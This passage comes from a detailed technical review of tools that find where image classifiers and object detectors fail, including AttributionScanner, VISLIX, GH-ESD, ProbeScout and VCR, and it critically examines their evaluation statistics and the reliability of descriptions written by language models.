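| Waterbirds, original model | 85.7% | 83.0% | 82.8% | 0.005 |
| Waterbirds, experts' marks | 89.6% | 86.4% | 79.8% | 0.195 |
| Waterbirds, spread marks | 90.4% | 87.4% | 77.9% | 0.274 |

One number in the table differs from the published one. Xuan and colleagues print 97.21170% as the core accuracy of the original CelebA model, which is lower than its spurious accuracy and does not give the reported RCS of 0.068. They probably dropped a digit, because 97.92117% gives exactly that RCS.

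On CelebA, RCS rose more than fivefold while ordinary accuracy hardly changed. The gap between core and spurious accuracy grew only from 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points, but RCS magnifies this change because both accuracies are close to 100%. Spurious accuracy also had little room to fall, since a model with no information about hair could still score about 95% by always answering "not gray". The direction of the change is encouraging, but we can't tell from these figures how much better the model became at recognising grey hair.

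The Waterbirds results are stronger. Ordinary accuracy rose by almost five percentage points on images where the background no longer predicts the bird, a figure that doesn't depend on heatmaps or noise. The published percentages match whole numbers of images out of 1,199, the size of the validation set, so the gain is 56 more correct images. Developers normally use the validation set to choose settings, which can make results on it slightly optimistic, so the separate test set of 5,794 images would have been a better check. Xuan and colleagues also don't report accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background, the usual measure on this dataset, so it is unclear whether waterbirds on land benefited or how the method compares with others designed for the same problem.

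A further weakness of RCS here is that Xuan and colleagues don't explain where their core regions came from, whereas Singla and colleagues had crowd workers check that their masks of core regions highlighted the same feature across many images. If Xuan and colleagues' regions came from Grad-CAM, RCS would share any errors in the heatmaps that guided the retraining. Training on noisy images may also have made the models better at handling noise in general, although this would not explain why spurious accuracy fell.

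### What the experts thought

None of the ten experts had seen AttributionScanner before or helped to write the paper, and six had more than five years of experience in machine learning. They thought aloud while working, then filled in a questionnaire with a seven-point scale. Eight strongly agreed that the tool helps to validate models. Five strongly agreed and three agreed that it was user-friendly and understandable. One expert said the tool "guides me to find where I should look".

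The synthetic pictures were the least convincing part of the design. Nine experts agreed or strongly agreed that the pictures helped them understand a group's pattern, but when asked whether the pictures alone were enough to understand the group's contents, two were neutral or somewhat disagreed. Eight strongly agreed that the pictures worked well with the other panels. One expert asked for plain text, such as the label and the prediction, instead of abbreviations like "TN" for true negative.

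All ten experts were confident in their findings, but nobody scored those findings. Xuan and colleagues present each case study as a single account, without reporting how many experts found each fault or how many groups they misjudged. The study also didn't compare AttributionScanner with another tool. The experts might have found the same backgrounds using a scatterplot of ordinary embeddings with heatmaps on request.

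### How far to trust the heatmaps

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether such explanations help people find faults they don't already know about. They trained models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Heatmaps revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for and used images that contained them. The blur was harder to detect, and some heatmaps highlighted a tag even when the model did not rely on it. In a study with 200 people, those who had not been told about possible faults could not reliably detect them with any of the explanations. The researchers tested four other heatmap methods but not Grad-CAM, and they did not group the images they showed people. AttributionScanner might do better, because 50 photos with heat on the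 background are harder to dismiss than one. But a heatmap cannot single out a region when a blur or colour cast covers the whole picture.

An exercise in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows a different problem with Grad-CAM. The model had learned to associate a white square in the corner with "automobile". The hottest point of the heatmap was always on the square when it was present, and was still in that corner in 92% of images without it. The textbook counts this as a strength, since it exposes the fault even when the square is absent. For AttributionScanner, it has both benefits and drawbacks, because the weighted vector would then describe whatever was in the corner, and the tool would group images with similar corners.

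Grouping by heatmap has had mixed results elsewhere. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy, an older method that clusters the heatmaps themselves, and found that it worked poorly with complex features and very rare subgroups. A fault that affects only a few dozen images, such as those of waterbirds on land in the training set, may be just as hard to separate with k-means.

AttributionScanner is also designed for networks with convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer. Many current image models are instead transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Singla and colleagues found an average RCS of 0.23 for the transformers they tested and 0.41 for the convolutional networks, so the models the tool leaves out rely more on irrelevant regions by this measure. Xuan and colleagues note that other heatmap methods could replace Grad-CAM, but they tested only ResNet-50 on hair colour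 and don't show results for a transformer.

Editing the image gives a more direct test of what a model uses. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) covered the written annotations on 200 chest X-rays with realistic tissue. The transformer's attention to the lungs rose by half on average in the images where the annotation had been the problem, and stayed the same in the others. An earlier attempt with a plain grey patch had failed because the patch attracted attention, and tests that cover regions with noise may have the same problem. A user of AttributionScanner could test a suspicious group in a similar way by replacing the backgrounds and counting how many predictions change.

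There is some independent evidence that heatmaps help to find subgroups. *ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini and colleagues, 2024) added Grad-CAM heatmaps to Domino, an automatic method for finding subgroups, and to two similar methods. All three improved on datasets that included CelebA and Waterbirds, but the comparison involved only algorithms. To test whether the mosaic helps people, researchers would need to plant faults in several models, give half the participants the mosaic and the other half groups of ordinary embeddings, and count the faults each half finds.

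## VibE and VISLIX: groups described by foundation models

In AttributionScanner, users have to describe each group of images themselves. A foundation model, a large general-purpose model such as GPT-4, can write the description instead. A developer can then paste the description into a bug report, use it to search for similar images, or test whether it predicts errors. But the model can write an equally fluent description of images that have little in common, or name a cause that the images don't support.

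Early methods described groups with existing text. According to *CB-SLICE* (2026), Domino groups images in CLIP's joint image-text space and then retrieves the text that best matches each group. VibE and VISLIX instead ask a language model to write its own description of what each group contains and what might cause the errors.

### VibE: from a cluster to a comparison

Apple presented VibE in 2025 as a way to find out where and why vision models fail when the images have no annotations. It relies on foundation models such as CLIP and GPT-4. A developer works through five steps:

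1. VibE sorts the images into subgroups by their embeddings.
2. A language model summarises what the images in a subgroup have in common.
3. VibE suggests possible causes of the errors.
4. The developer types in a concept, such as "wet road", and VibE finds matching images.
5. The developer compares the error rates of two subgroups, leaving out any images that belong to both.

The third step takes its idea from VisDiff, a method for describing how two sets of images differ. According to *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026), VisDiff has two stages. First, BLIP-2, a vision-language model, captions the images, and GPT-4 proposes differences based on the captions. CLIP then ranks the proposals by comparing them with the images. The second set is important because a summary of the errors alone can mislead. If 80% of the misclassified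 night photos show a wet road, "wet road" looks like a cause, but not if 80% of the correctly classified ones do too.

The fifth step avoids a different mistake. In this invented example, a developer compares night photos with photos taken in the rain:

| | Photos | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Rain | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Both (rainy nights) | 60 | 15 | 25% |
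| Night without rain | 40 | 15 | 37.5% |
| Rain by day | 40 | 5 | 12.5% |

Removing the 60 photos that the two groups share widens the gap between their error rates from 10 points to 25. The standard error of the gap between these smaller groups is about nine points, so a 25-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. An ordinary significance test on the full groups would also count the shared photos twice, as if they were independent evidence.

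Leaving out the shared images, however, means that the developer is now comparing dry nights with rainy days. If the model failed only on rainy nights, this would remove every error from both groups, and the comparison would show no problem. A developer should therefore look at the shared images separately before dropping them.

Apple's team applied VibE to three vision tasks and interviewed experts about it. This can show that developers find a workflow useful, but measuring how often the descriptions are true requires a more direct test, such as the one used for VISLIX, in which experts rated the explanations.

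### VISLIX: grouping errors without metadata

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find. The team included several of AttributionScanner's designers, and some of them worked at Bosch.

A predicted box usually counts as correct if its overlap with the labelled box is more than 0.5. The overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and one lies 40 pixels to the side of the other, the overlap is 6,000 / 14,000 = 0.43. The detector has then made two errors, a false positive for its box and a false negative for the labelled object, although its box covers most of the object. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found.

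VISLIX computes an embedding for each detection rather than for the whole image, because one street scene can contain nine cars that the detector found and one that it missed. It crops the image to the detection's box and to a region twice that size, embeds both crops with BLIP-2, and joins the two embeddings. In one case, a detector had mistaken three barrels for a car. The larger crop showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar, which probably explains the mistake.

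UMAP reduces the embeddings of the errors to ten dimensions. HDBSCAN, which finds clusters in dense regions, then groups the errors and leaves out isolated ones. A separate two-dimensional map displays the groups, so its distortions don't affect the grouping.

To compute precision and recall, VISLIX has to add some correct detections to each group of errors. It takes those that lie close to the group in the embedding space. The cut-off is the average distance between an error in the group and its nearest neighbour.

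### How VISLIX writes an explanation

VISLIX uses two models to explain each error. LLaVA, a vision-language model, takes the image crops and answers fixed questions about the weather, the lighting and anything blocking the view. GPT-3.5 receives these answers but not the image, and generates up to ten more questions. It then describes the scene and gives the most likely cause of the error. Processing the person detector's 2,874 errors took 14.6 hours on one older graphics card, or about 18 seconds per error, so VISLIX does this beforehand.

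GPT-3.5 next combines the individual explanations into one for the whole group, in no more than 70 words. To reduce the effect of mistakes, VISLIX gives it only the most typical explanations, up to 80% of the group, and prompts it to state only the most likely reason.

These measures make the text clearer but can leave out a minority of the errors. The supplement to *VISLIX* shows a group of 23 false positives from the car detector, mostly buses with a few trucks. The explanation written from the most typical errors mentions only buses, while one written from a random 80% also mentions trucks. Yan and colleagues prefer the first because it is more focused, but the second describes the whole group better.

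Users can correct the text by hand or narrow a group by searching within it. One expert found trucks in a group that VISLIX had described in terms of buses. He searched for "errors caused by buses", adjusted the cut-off to exclude the trucks and replaced the original group with the result.

### Following a hypothesis about snow

The same expert noticed snow in some of the car detector's errors and wondered whether it was a cause. He typed "Car in the snow weather" into the search box. VISLIX compared this phrase with its written explanations of the errors and returned the closest matches. The expert adjusted the result with a slider, then saved five false positives and eight false negatives as a group.

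In VISLIX, the detector had a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27 for the group, compared with 0.80 and 0.78 overall. He concluded from the images and explanations that cars can be harder to detect when they are covered by snow or branches or when visibility is poor.

The published figures imply that the group included only three correct detections, because 3 / 8 = 0.38 and 3 / 11 = 0.27. Such a low recall is unlikely to be due to chance. If the detector found 78% of cars in snow, it would find three or fewer out of 11 about once in 2,000 random samples.

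But these 11 cars are not a random sample. VISLIX searches only the errors, since it writes no explanations for correct detections. It then adds correct detections that closely resemble the errors, whether or not they show snow. Suppose the validation images contained 36 cars in snow and the detector missed eight. Its recall would be 78%, the same as for all cars. VISLIX would still report 27% if only three of the 28 detected cars resembled the errors closely enough to be added. A fair test would first find all the cars in snow and then count how many the detector missed.

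The low figures are therefore weak evidence that snow caused the errors. The search is more useful for collecting similar failures, which a developer can inspect and then compare with a full set of snowy images.

### What six experts found

Yan and colleagues recruited six people from industry who had worked on driver assistance and autonomous driving for an average of 6.7 years. After a ten-minute tutorial, each used VISLIX for half an hour while thinking aloud. Three examined detectors for cars and people, and the other three examined detectors for dogs and chairs. All the detectors had been trained on PASCAL, a standard collection of everyday photos.

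For cars, VISLIX reduced 395 errors to 13 groups. All three experts recognised that one group came from airports, where the detector mistook trucks and aeroplanes for cars. One expert also noticed that some supposed false positives were real cars that the labeller had missed. For chairs, the experts agreed that most failures involved people sitting on the chairs. One expert searched for couches and suspected that the labels were inconsistent. VISLIX doesn't show the labelled boxes alongside incorrect detections, which makes such suspicions harder to confirm.

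Another expert found a group that the clustering had missed. He saw a dense patch on the person detector's map, drew a box around it and found many photos of people with horses. Precision there was 0.32, compared with 0.61 overall. The experts saved eight groups for this detector. The researchers then trained it for one more pass on images chosen either by their similarity to the groups' images or by how well they matched the written descriptions.

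| Person detector | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Before retraining | 75.4% |
| Retrained on the original images | 72.7% |
| Retrained on images similar to the groups | 78.8% |
| Retrained on images matching the descriptions | 78.5% |

Average precision combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. The gain suggests that the groups captured real weaknesses, though the researchers measured it on the same validation images where they had found the groups. The descriptions did not raise overall performance more than the images alone, but they did somewhat better within the eight groups, perhaps because a text search finds more varied examples.

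Yan and colleagues also ran VISLIX on the Waterbirds validation images from AttributionScanner's case study. AttributionScanner's seven least accurate groups all pointed to backgrounds, while VISLIX picked out particular species, such as mallards that the model misclassified as landbirds. VISLIX also found a group of towhees, which are landbirds, mislabelled as waterbirds. The two tools' groups overlapped little, so a developer could learn from both.

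### When a fluent description is wrong

The experts rated whether the explanations for the two detectors they had not explored were correct for a sample of each group's errors. They agreed with 65%, disagreed with 14% and were neutral about the rest. These ratings measure whether an explanation seems right to an experienced person, which is weaker evidence than showing that the stated cause is real. The experts also read each explanation before giving their own view, which may have swayed them.

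The worst explanations failed in two ways. In one group, the dog detector had drawn boxes around only part of a dog, often near towels and pillows. Most of the individual explanations described this problem, but when GPT-3.5 summarised them, it wrongly wrote that the detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog. In another group, the chair detector's boxes were tiny, but VISLIX attributed the errors to fabric and reflective surfaces. Telling the model how small the boxes were made little difference.

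Individual explanations can also contradict themselves. One describes "a sunny day with a dark nighttime lighting condition", a mistake readers can spot without seeing the photo. A plausible cause is harder to reject. For example, people partly hidden by furniture are also common among correct detections, but VISLIX doesn't compare errors with correct detections when it writes an explanation. Yan and colleagues suggest adding this comparison.

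*CB-SLICE* argues more broadly that when a second model is used to explain the first, its explanation may be inaccurate or biased because it has no access to how the first one works. Two of the six experts also found some of VISLIX's explanations superficial. The explanation is best treated as a hypothesis about which images the model gets wrong, which a developer can test without knowing how the model works. Later experiments with users found that even a correct description of a coherent group can mislead people about the rest of the data.

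Both tools leave much of this checking to the user. VibE offers concept search and subgroup comparison. VISLIX shows the images next to the text, which users can edit or replace, but its search for new groups starts from the errors.

### GH-ESD: hypotheses first, images second

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, reverse the order. Their method, also from Apple, begins with hypotheses and then looks for objects that fit them. In the first version of the paper, *SliceLens* (2025), they argue that clusters of the kind VISLIX uses may have no coherent meaning connected with the errors. The new method has four steps:

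1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from Google, reads a short description of the task and lists situations in which a detector might fail, such as "bicycle at night".
2. A vision-language model describes objects in a sample of the images. A language model turns recurring details into more hypotheses.
3. Qwen2.5-VL, another vision-language model, says whether each object fits each hypothesis.
4. The program checks whether the error rate rises as the fit improves.

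In the third step, the program does not just record "yes" or "no". It takes the model's raw scores for the two words, y and n, and computes

matching score = eʸ / (eʸ + eⁿ).

If y is 2 higher than n, the matching score is 0.88. Calculating the score this way worked much better than asking the model to give a number.

The fourth step can reject plausible hypotheses. In the bicycle example in *SliceLens*, errors became more common as objects more closely matched "bicycle obscured by a person", but less common as they more closely matched "bicycle at night", so the method dropped the night hypothesis.

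The test is weaker than it looks, however. The program takes objects with a matching score above 0.5 and slides a window along the ranking. In each window it fits a straight line to the errors, and it accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2, or two percentage points of error for each 0.1 of matching score. Consider a window of 100 objects with an error rate of 20% and a standard deviation of 0.1 in their matching scores. The standard error of the slope is

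√(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.1 × √100) = 0.4,

twice the threshold. A hypothesis unrelated to the errors would pass about 31% of the time in this one window, and the method takes the best result from many. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a significance test and a correction for multiple comparisons. It performed about as well on their benchmark, and is the safer choice.

### The benchmark and its results

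To test the method, Zhang and colleagues collected the errors of four detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, on more than 12,000 images. Three researchers defined 42 kinds of error, half for detection and half for segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours deciding which objects belonged to each kind.

The main measure, precision@10, is the share of a method's ten top-ranked objects that belong to the right group. The rivals were FACTS, which clusters embeddings, and two methods that tag images with attributes. The stronger of these, from *HiBug2* (2025), searches for combinations of tags with high error rates. Zhang and colleagues ran it with two language models:

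| Detection errors | Precision@5 | Precision@10 | Precision@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS, adapted | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| HiBug, adapted | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| HiBug2 with GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| HiBug2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The first version of the paper reported a lead of 0.42 because the best competing method scored 0.31. Adding HiBug2 to the comparison reduced the lead to 0.10. On segmentation, GH-ESD scored 0.805, with no other method for comparison.

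A high-scoring description can still be wrong, and a developer who believed it would collect the wrong training images. For people inside cars whom the detectors missed, the top-scoring hypothesis was "out of focus person", although nine of its top ten objects were people in cars. For partly hidden aeroplanes with poorly drawn outlines, it was "airplanes with custom paint jobs", and again nine of its top ten objects belonged to the group.

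Zhang and colleagues assessed the descriptions separately. They found that 74% of GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses matched a known kind of error, compared with 36% of HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged the matches, had also helped to write GH-ESD's hypotheses and may favour its own wording.

The benchmark also makes false hypotheses easier to reject than in practice. The researchers replaced every prediction outside the defined groups with the correct answer, which removed all unexplained errors. A real test set contains many such errors, and some will fit a false hypothesis by chance.

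Most of the benefit came from general knowledge. Hypotheses based only on the task description reached a precision@10 of 0.62, while those drawn from the images reached 0.21. A developer can so get a useful list of possible faults before looking at any data. Faults specific to one dataset are harder to guess, and combining the two sources raised the score to 0.73.

The researchers also retrained a bicycle detector with more weight on bicycles partly hidden by people. Average precision rose from 27.2% to 33.6%, compared with 28.6% for ordinary retraining. The weighted retraining used a learning rate five times as high, so the extra weight may not account for the whole difference.

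Like VibE and VISLIX, GH-ESD has an interactive version. Users discuss possible failures with a language model, choose which hypotheses to test, and see a chart of the performance of the model being analysed against the matching score. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate it on Waterbirds but report no user study.

### Would newer models do better?

VISLIX used GPT-3.5, LLaVA and BLIP-2, which are now several generations old. Yan and colleagues' ratings apply only to these three models, though they designed VISLIX so that developers can swap in newer ones.

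GH-ESD provides some evidence on which part of the process to upgrade. On a set of photos with misleading backgrounds, changing the language model that wrote the hypotheses made almost no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.69, GPT-4o 0.68 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.67. The model that matched hypotheses to images mattered more:

| Matching model | Precision@10 | Time per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
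| SigLIP | 0.51 | 0.1 seconds, after computing embeddings |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.69 | 10 seconds |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 5 minutes |

SigLIP compares embeddings, much as CLIP does, so its low score suggests that a tool with CLIP-style search should have a slower model check the results before it computes an error rate. *HiBug2* argues correctly that a few wrong tags hardly change a group's average, but a larger number of false alarms can noticeably distort a subgroup's accuracy, as in the earlier night-photo example.

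GPT-5.2, from late 2025, is the newest model in these comparisons, and it only supplied tags for HiBug2, so none of the three evaluations tests a 2026 model at writing group descriptions. Newer models should make fewer of VISLIX's mistakes, but they may still get spatial details wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of basic tasks, misjudged positions, directions or paths in images caused 31% of the wrong answers, and miscounted objects caused another 23%. These percentages don't show how often models fail, but they are a reason to check any explanation that depends on where an object is or what it hides.

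## ProbeScout and Visual Concept Reviewer: adding searchable attributes to images

To compute an error rate for a written explanation such as "cars in snow", a developer has to find every image that fits the description, including those the model got right. In a table, this takes one filter, and a program such as Divisi can search the columns for combinations of values on which the model does badly. Know Your Data gave images only a fixed set of such columns. ProbeScout, which a team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) presented in September 2026, adds a column for any attribute that a user names. Visual Concept Reviewer (VCR), from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Bosch, cuts images into pieces and makes a column for each kind of piece that recurs.

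### How ProbeScout learns an attribute

*ProbeScout* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses image requests with several conditions, such as a crossroads with traffic lights at dusk. CLIP-style search gives each image a single similarity score for the whole request, so a strong match on one condition can hide a failure on another. In *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026), plain CLIP search put the right image in the top ten only 23% of the time when requests described several objects with given colours, shapes and sizes. A vision-language model can check each condition separately, but running it on every image takes a lot of computation, especially if the user keeps changing the request.

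ProbeScout therefore asks about a few images and generalises from the answers:

1. The user types the conditions or supplies example images. From the examples, Qwen-VL-Max, a vision-language model from Alibaba, proposes up to six attributes for the user to confirm.
2. The program picks 100 varied images, and the model says whether each has each attribute.
3. Two quick scorers train on the answers and help to choose the next 50 images, favouring those on which they disagree. Ten of the 50 stay out of training as a check. This step repeats until the budget runs out.
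4. ProbeScout trains eight probes for each attribute. A probe is a small scorer that reads an image's SigLIP embedding and estimates the probability that the image has the attribute.

The embeddings never change, so a new attribute requires only new probes, and old probes can be reused in later searches. The eight probes differ in design. For example, two use separate patches of the image, and three also train on images for which the model has not been queried.

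To combine the results, ProbeScout rescales the probe scores and averages them into one support value, u, for each attribute. A soft gate then turns u into a value between 0 and 1:

gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − θ) / T)),

where θ is the threshold and T sets how gradual the change is around it. The program multiplies the gates to get a conjunction score. The table shows two invented photos, with θ = 0.5 and T = 0.1:

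| | Photo A: support | Photo A: gate | Photo B: support | Photo B: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroads | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.73 |
| Traffic lights | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 0.73 |
| Dusk | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.73 |
| Average support, and product of gates | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.39 |

Photo A shows a crossroads with traffic lights in daylight. Its average support equals photo B's, but its product is only a quarter of B's because it fails the third condition. Finally, ProbeScout multiplies each product by 0.75 + 0.25 × H, where H is the image's similarity to the whole request, from 0 to 1. Even if H were 1 for photo A and 0 for photo B, B would still score higher, at 0.29 to A's 0.10.

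The attributes describe the whole image, so the product cannot check whether they belong to the same object. An image of a grey car beside a red bus satisfies both "red" and "car". Zhang and colleagues similarly object that combining tags cannot express "a dumpster that looks like a truck". Lv and colleagues accept that spatial relations need particular care.

### Near misses and feedback on one attribute

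ProbeScout displays the scores as parallel coordinates, a chart that has one vertical axis per score and draws each image as a line across all the axes. The axis for the overall score expands into axes for the attributes, and each attribute expands into its eight probes. In a search for Hyundai hatchbacks, a user can select high values for "Hyundai" and low values for "hatchback", and the linked gallery shows near misses such as Hyundai sedans and SUVs. Expanding the "hatchback" axis shows whether all eight probes give these cars low scores or only some do.

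The tool also clusters the images in two ways, by how they rank on the scores and by how they look. Images that look alike but have very different scores may point to a faulty attribute. Both clusterings use the full data, so distortion on the accompanying map does not affect them. Other filters list up to 50 images at a time, such as those closest to the middle of a gate. A Venn diagram shows how many images the user's selections share.

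Users can mark an image as a match, a non-match or uncertain. For a non-match, ProbeScout suggests that the attribute with the lowest gate failed, and the user confirms or changes this. In one session, the tool wrongly picked "Hyundai" as the failed attribute for a Hyundai SUV, and the participant changed it to "hatchback". Without this correction, the program would have treated the Hyundai as an example of another make.

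Feedback changes the weights given to the probes and attributes, but not the probes themselves. An update therefore takes seconds, but it cannot add a distinction that none of the probes has learned. Users can compare the rankings before and after an update and undo it. A participant looking for sheep-shearing undid an update after one extra image lowered average precision on the validation images from 95.7% to 92.9%. However, the validation labels also come from the vision-language model, so a falling score can mean the user has corrected one of its mistakes. The same participant overruled the model on a photo of someone holding a sheep and scissors, with wool on the ground, which the model had not labelled as shearing.

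### Scores on 17 tasks

Lv and colleagues tested the initial rankings, before any feedback, on 17 retrieval tasks. Seven came from Stanford Cars, eight from HICO-DET, which shows people doing things with objects, and two from CelebA. A separate comparison on ten tasks included a vision-language model that answered questions about every image. Average precision is 100% if all the matching images rank above all the others. F1 combines precision and recall at one cut-off:

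F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| | Average precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| **17 tasks** | | |
| Best embedding search | 65.7% | 54.7% |
| Best single type of probe | 79.9% | 66.8% |
| ProbeScout | 83.2% | 72.3% |
| **10 tasks** | | |
| Best embedding search | 77.8% | 61.5% |
| Questions about every image | 66.9% | 63.8% |
| ProbeScout | 87.0% | 72.2% |

ProbeScout should beat the embedding searches, because they did not learn from the model's answers. Its lead over questioning the model about every image is more surprising, because ProbeScout had answers for at most 2% of each collection. Lv and colleagues suggest that the model's confidence scores were too coarse to rank images well. That would explain the 20-point gap in average precision better than the eight-point gap in F1. The probe may also have done better because it learns from many answers at once, which can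 smooth out isolated mistakes. Eight of the ten tasks were about car makes and body types, so the lead may not hold for other subjects.

Asking more questions helped most at first. In a simpler version without the whole-request similarity, average precision was 35.4% with 50 images per task, 75.7% with 150 and 81.5% with 300. Reusing old probes for 12 new combinations gave an average precision of 75.6%, against 49.0% for embedding search. For Dodge SUVs, however, average precision was 86.2% but F1 was only 24.3%. The images were ranked well, but the cut-offs came from the earlier searches and were so poor that using them to count Dodge SUVs would have given a badly wrong number.

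To measure the value of feedback, three to five researchers worked on each task for up to ten minutes:

| | Average precision on 17 tasks |
|---|---|
| Initial ranking | 83.2% |
| Feedback on the top results only | 82.8% |
| Diagnostic filters with the model's answers | 83.4% |
| All views with human feedback | 85.2% |

Judging only the top results made the ranking slightly worse, which supports using the other views as well. But the full system's gain is small and uneven. More than a third of it comes from BMW sedans, where the score rose from 80.5% to 92.8%, and scores fell on two tasks. The study shows that users can collect images that fit a description, which is one step in finding a classifier's weak subgroups, but Lv and colleagues did not test whether users find those subgroups with ProbeScout.

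### Errors in the reference annotations

Lv and colleagues first drew tasks at random from six datasets. When they inspected the results, they found images with wrong annotations, such as one of a person wearing glasses that was labelled negative for "eyeglasses". They dropped tasks with faulty evaluation labels, and the 17 that remained came from only three datasets. They corrected the annotations for another task, Dodge wagons, and used it in the ten-task comparison.

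Dropping such tasks is reasonable. If 20 images match a request but five lack the right annotation, a tool that returns exactly those 20 will score a precision of 75%. But Lv and colleagues chose which tasks to drop after seeing results and don't say how many they dropped. People are more likely to inspect a task where the tool disagrees with the annotations than one where both are wrong in the same way, so the selection may have raised ProbeScout's average.

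Errors also remain in the tasks they kept, which include two of their four printed examples of doubtful annotations. The two CelebA tasks had the lowest initial scores, 64.4% for grey-haired men with glasses and 52.8% for smiling people with glasses and a necktie. Wu and colleagues judged 30% of CelebA's positive "necktie" labels wrong, although they looked at cropped faces, which can leave out a tie. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) estimates that about 15% of the images have an error in at least one of five attributes, which include glasses, smiles and neckties. Some of ProbeScout's apparent mistakes on these tasks are therefore probably correct.

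### Visual Concept Reviewer: attributes from pieces of images

ProbeScout needs a user to name the attributes. VCR, which Xu, Dhanani and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstration of VCR*, introduced for object detectors, starts without any names:

1. Segment Anything, a model from Meta, cuts each image into segments such as a wheel, a person or a patch of sky. VCR drops those that cover less than 1% of the image.
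2. Another model, MaskCLIP, gives each segment an embedding in a joint image-text space.
3. The k-means algorithm sorts the segments into groups, 500 by default. Each group is a visual concept.
4. VCR names each concept after the closest word in a list. If several concepts get the same word, it numbers them, as in "tree_1" and "tree_2".

The result is a table with one row for each pair of a predicted box and a labelled box. Some columns count the segments of each concept that overlap the boxes or a margin of, say, 50 pixels around them. Others give the size and shape of the box and the number of other boxes close to it. VCR then searches for combinations of up to three conditions under which the detector does badly. It ranks them by divergence, which is the average of a measure over the rows that meet the conditions minus its average over all rows. In the examples below, the measure is the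 overlap between predicted and labelled boxes.

A condition can also be the absence of a concept, since a detector that relies on wheels may miss a car whose wheels are hidden. But most concepts are absent from most boxes, so a plain search would return many useless results such as "sea without carrots". If 1,000 boxes are near the sea, and 400 of these are also near a boat and two near a carrot, then "sea without boats" is a new subgroup of 600, while "sea without carrots" has 998 members and is practically the same as "sea". VCR keeps an absence only if it changes the size of the subgroup enough, and it allows at most one absence per combination. With these limits, it searched 100,000 rows and 200 concepts within ten seconds, while one rival took over an hour with 75 concepts and another ran out of memory with 100.

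### Planted errors and six experts

In *VCR*, Xu, Dhanani and colleagues (2025) built 1,713 tests from three datasets. In each test, they chose a subgroup, such as small cars or people next to water, and shifted the detector's boxes so that their overlap with the labelled boxes was around 0.4, below the usual limit of 0.5. To score how well each method found the subgroup, they calculated the share of each result's ten worst objects that belonged to the subgroup, and took the highest share among the method's top ten results.

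On subgroups defined by colour, size or shape, VCR beat Domino by 0.21 to 0.29, depending on the dataset. The comparison is weak for size and shape, because VCR has columns for them and Domino doesn't. On subgroups defined by content, VCR's lead was 0.17 for driving scenes, 0.10 for Visual Genome and only 0.008 for COCO, a large set of everyday photos. VCR's own scores on COCO ranged from 0.41 for colour to 0.79 for content. Taking the best of ten results also inflates every method's score, since a user would not know which of the ten to trust.

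Six machine-learning experts from industry then used VCR to examine the real errors of a detector trained on COCO. The worst subgroup for cars was "pole, no road", with a divergence of −0.22, and the images showed poles in front of the cars. The detector also did badly on chairs near babies, who were sitting in them or blocking the view. For boats, the worst subgroup was "clouds", at −0.52, but the experts decided that clouds were not the cause. The boats were crowded together, and some labelled boxes contained several boats while others contained one. The experts could still find these problems through the subgroup because it contained similar errors, including errors in the labels. Some experts found it hard to interpret subgroups defined by the absence of a concept, such as chairs that the detector missed when there was no wall.

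### What a wrong attribute does to a subgroup

ProbeScout and VCR can both attach a wrong attribute to an image, but the consequences differ. In ProbeScout the user chooses the attribute's name, so mistakes change which images are in the subgroup. Suppose a collection has 100 Hyundai hatchbacks and a classifier is right about 60 of them. A search for them returns 70 of the hatchbacks and 30 sedans. Precision and recall are both 70%, so F1 is 70%, close to ProbeScout's average. The subgroup's measured size is correct, but its measured accuracy can be wrong. If the 70 hatchbacks are typical, the classifier is right about 42 of them. If it is also right about 27 of the sedans, measured accuracy is 69% instead of 60%. If the search missed the harder hatchbacks, and the classifier was right about only 12 of the 30 missed, measured accuracy rises to 75%.

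If VCR names a concept "pavement_3" but it really consists of road markings, the count and error rate are still correct for road markings, and the user can fix the name after looking at the segments. Bad clustering is more serious, as it can mix different things in one concept or split one thing across several. For example, "blue_color_6", a concept shown by Xu and colleagues, includes both advertising banners and portable toilets. If 300 boats near clouds are spread evenly over three cloud concepts and the minimum size is 150, none of the three will appear in the results. Users can merge concepts by giving them the same name, but splitting a mixed concept requires clustering all the segments again.

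Missed segments particularly affect subgroups defined by the absence of something. If 100 cars are near a pole and 80 of those are also near a road, the subgroup "pole, no road" should contain 20 cars. If the program misses the road in 10% of the 80 cases, eight of the subgroup's 28 members would not belong there.

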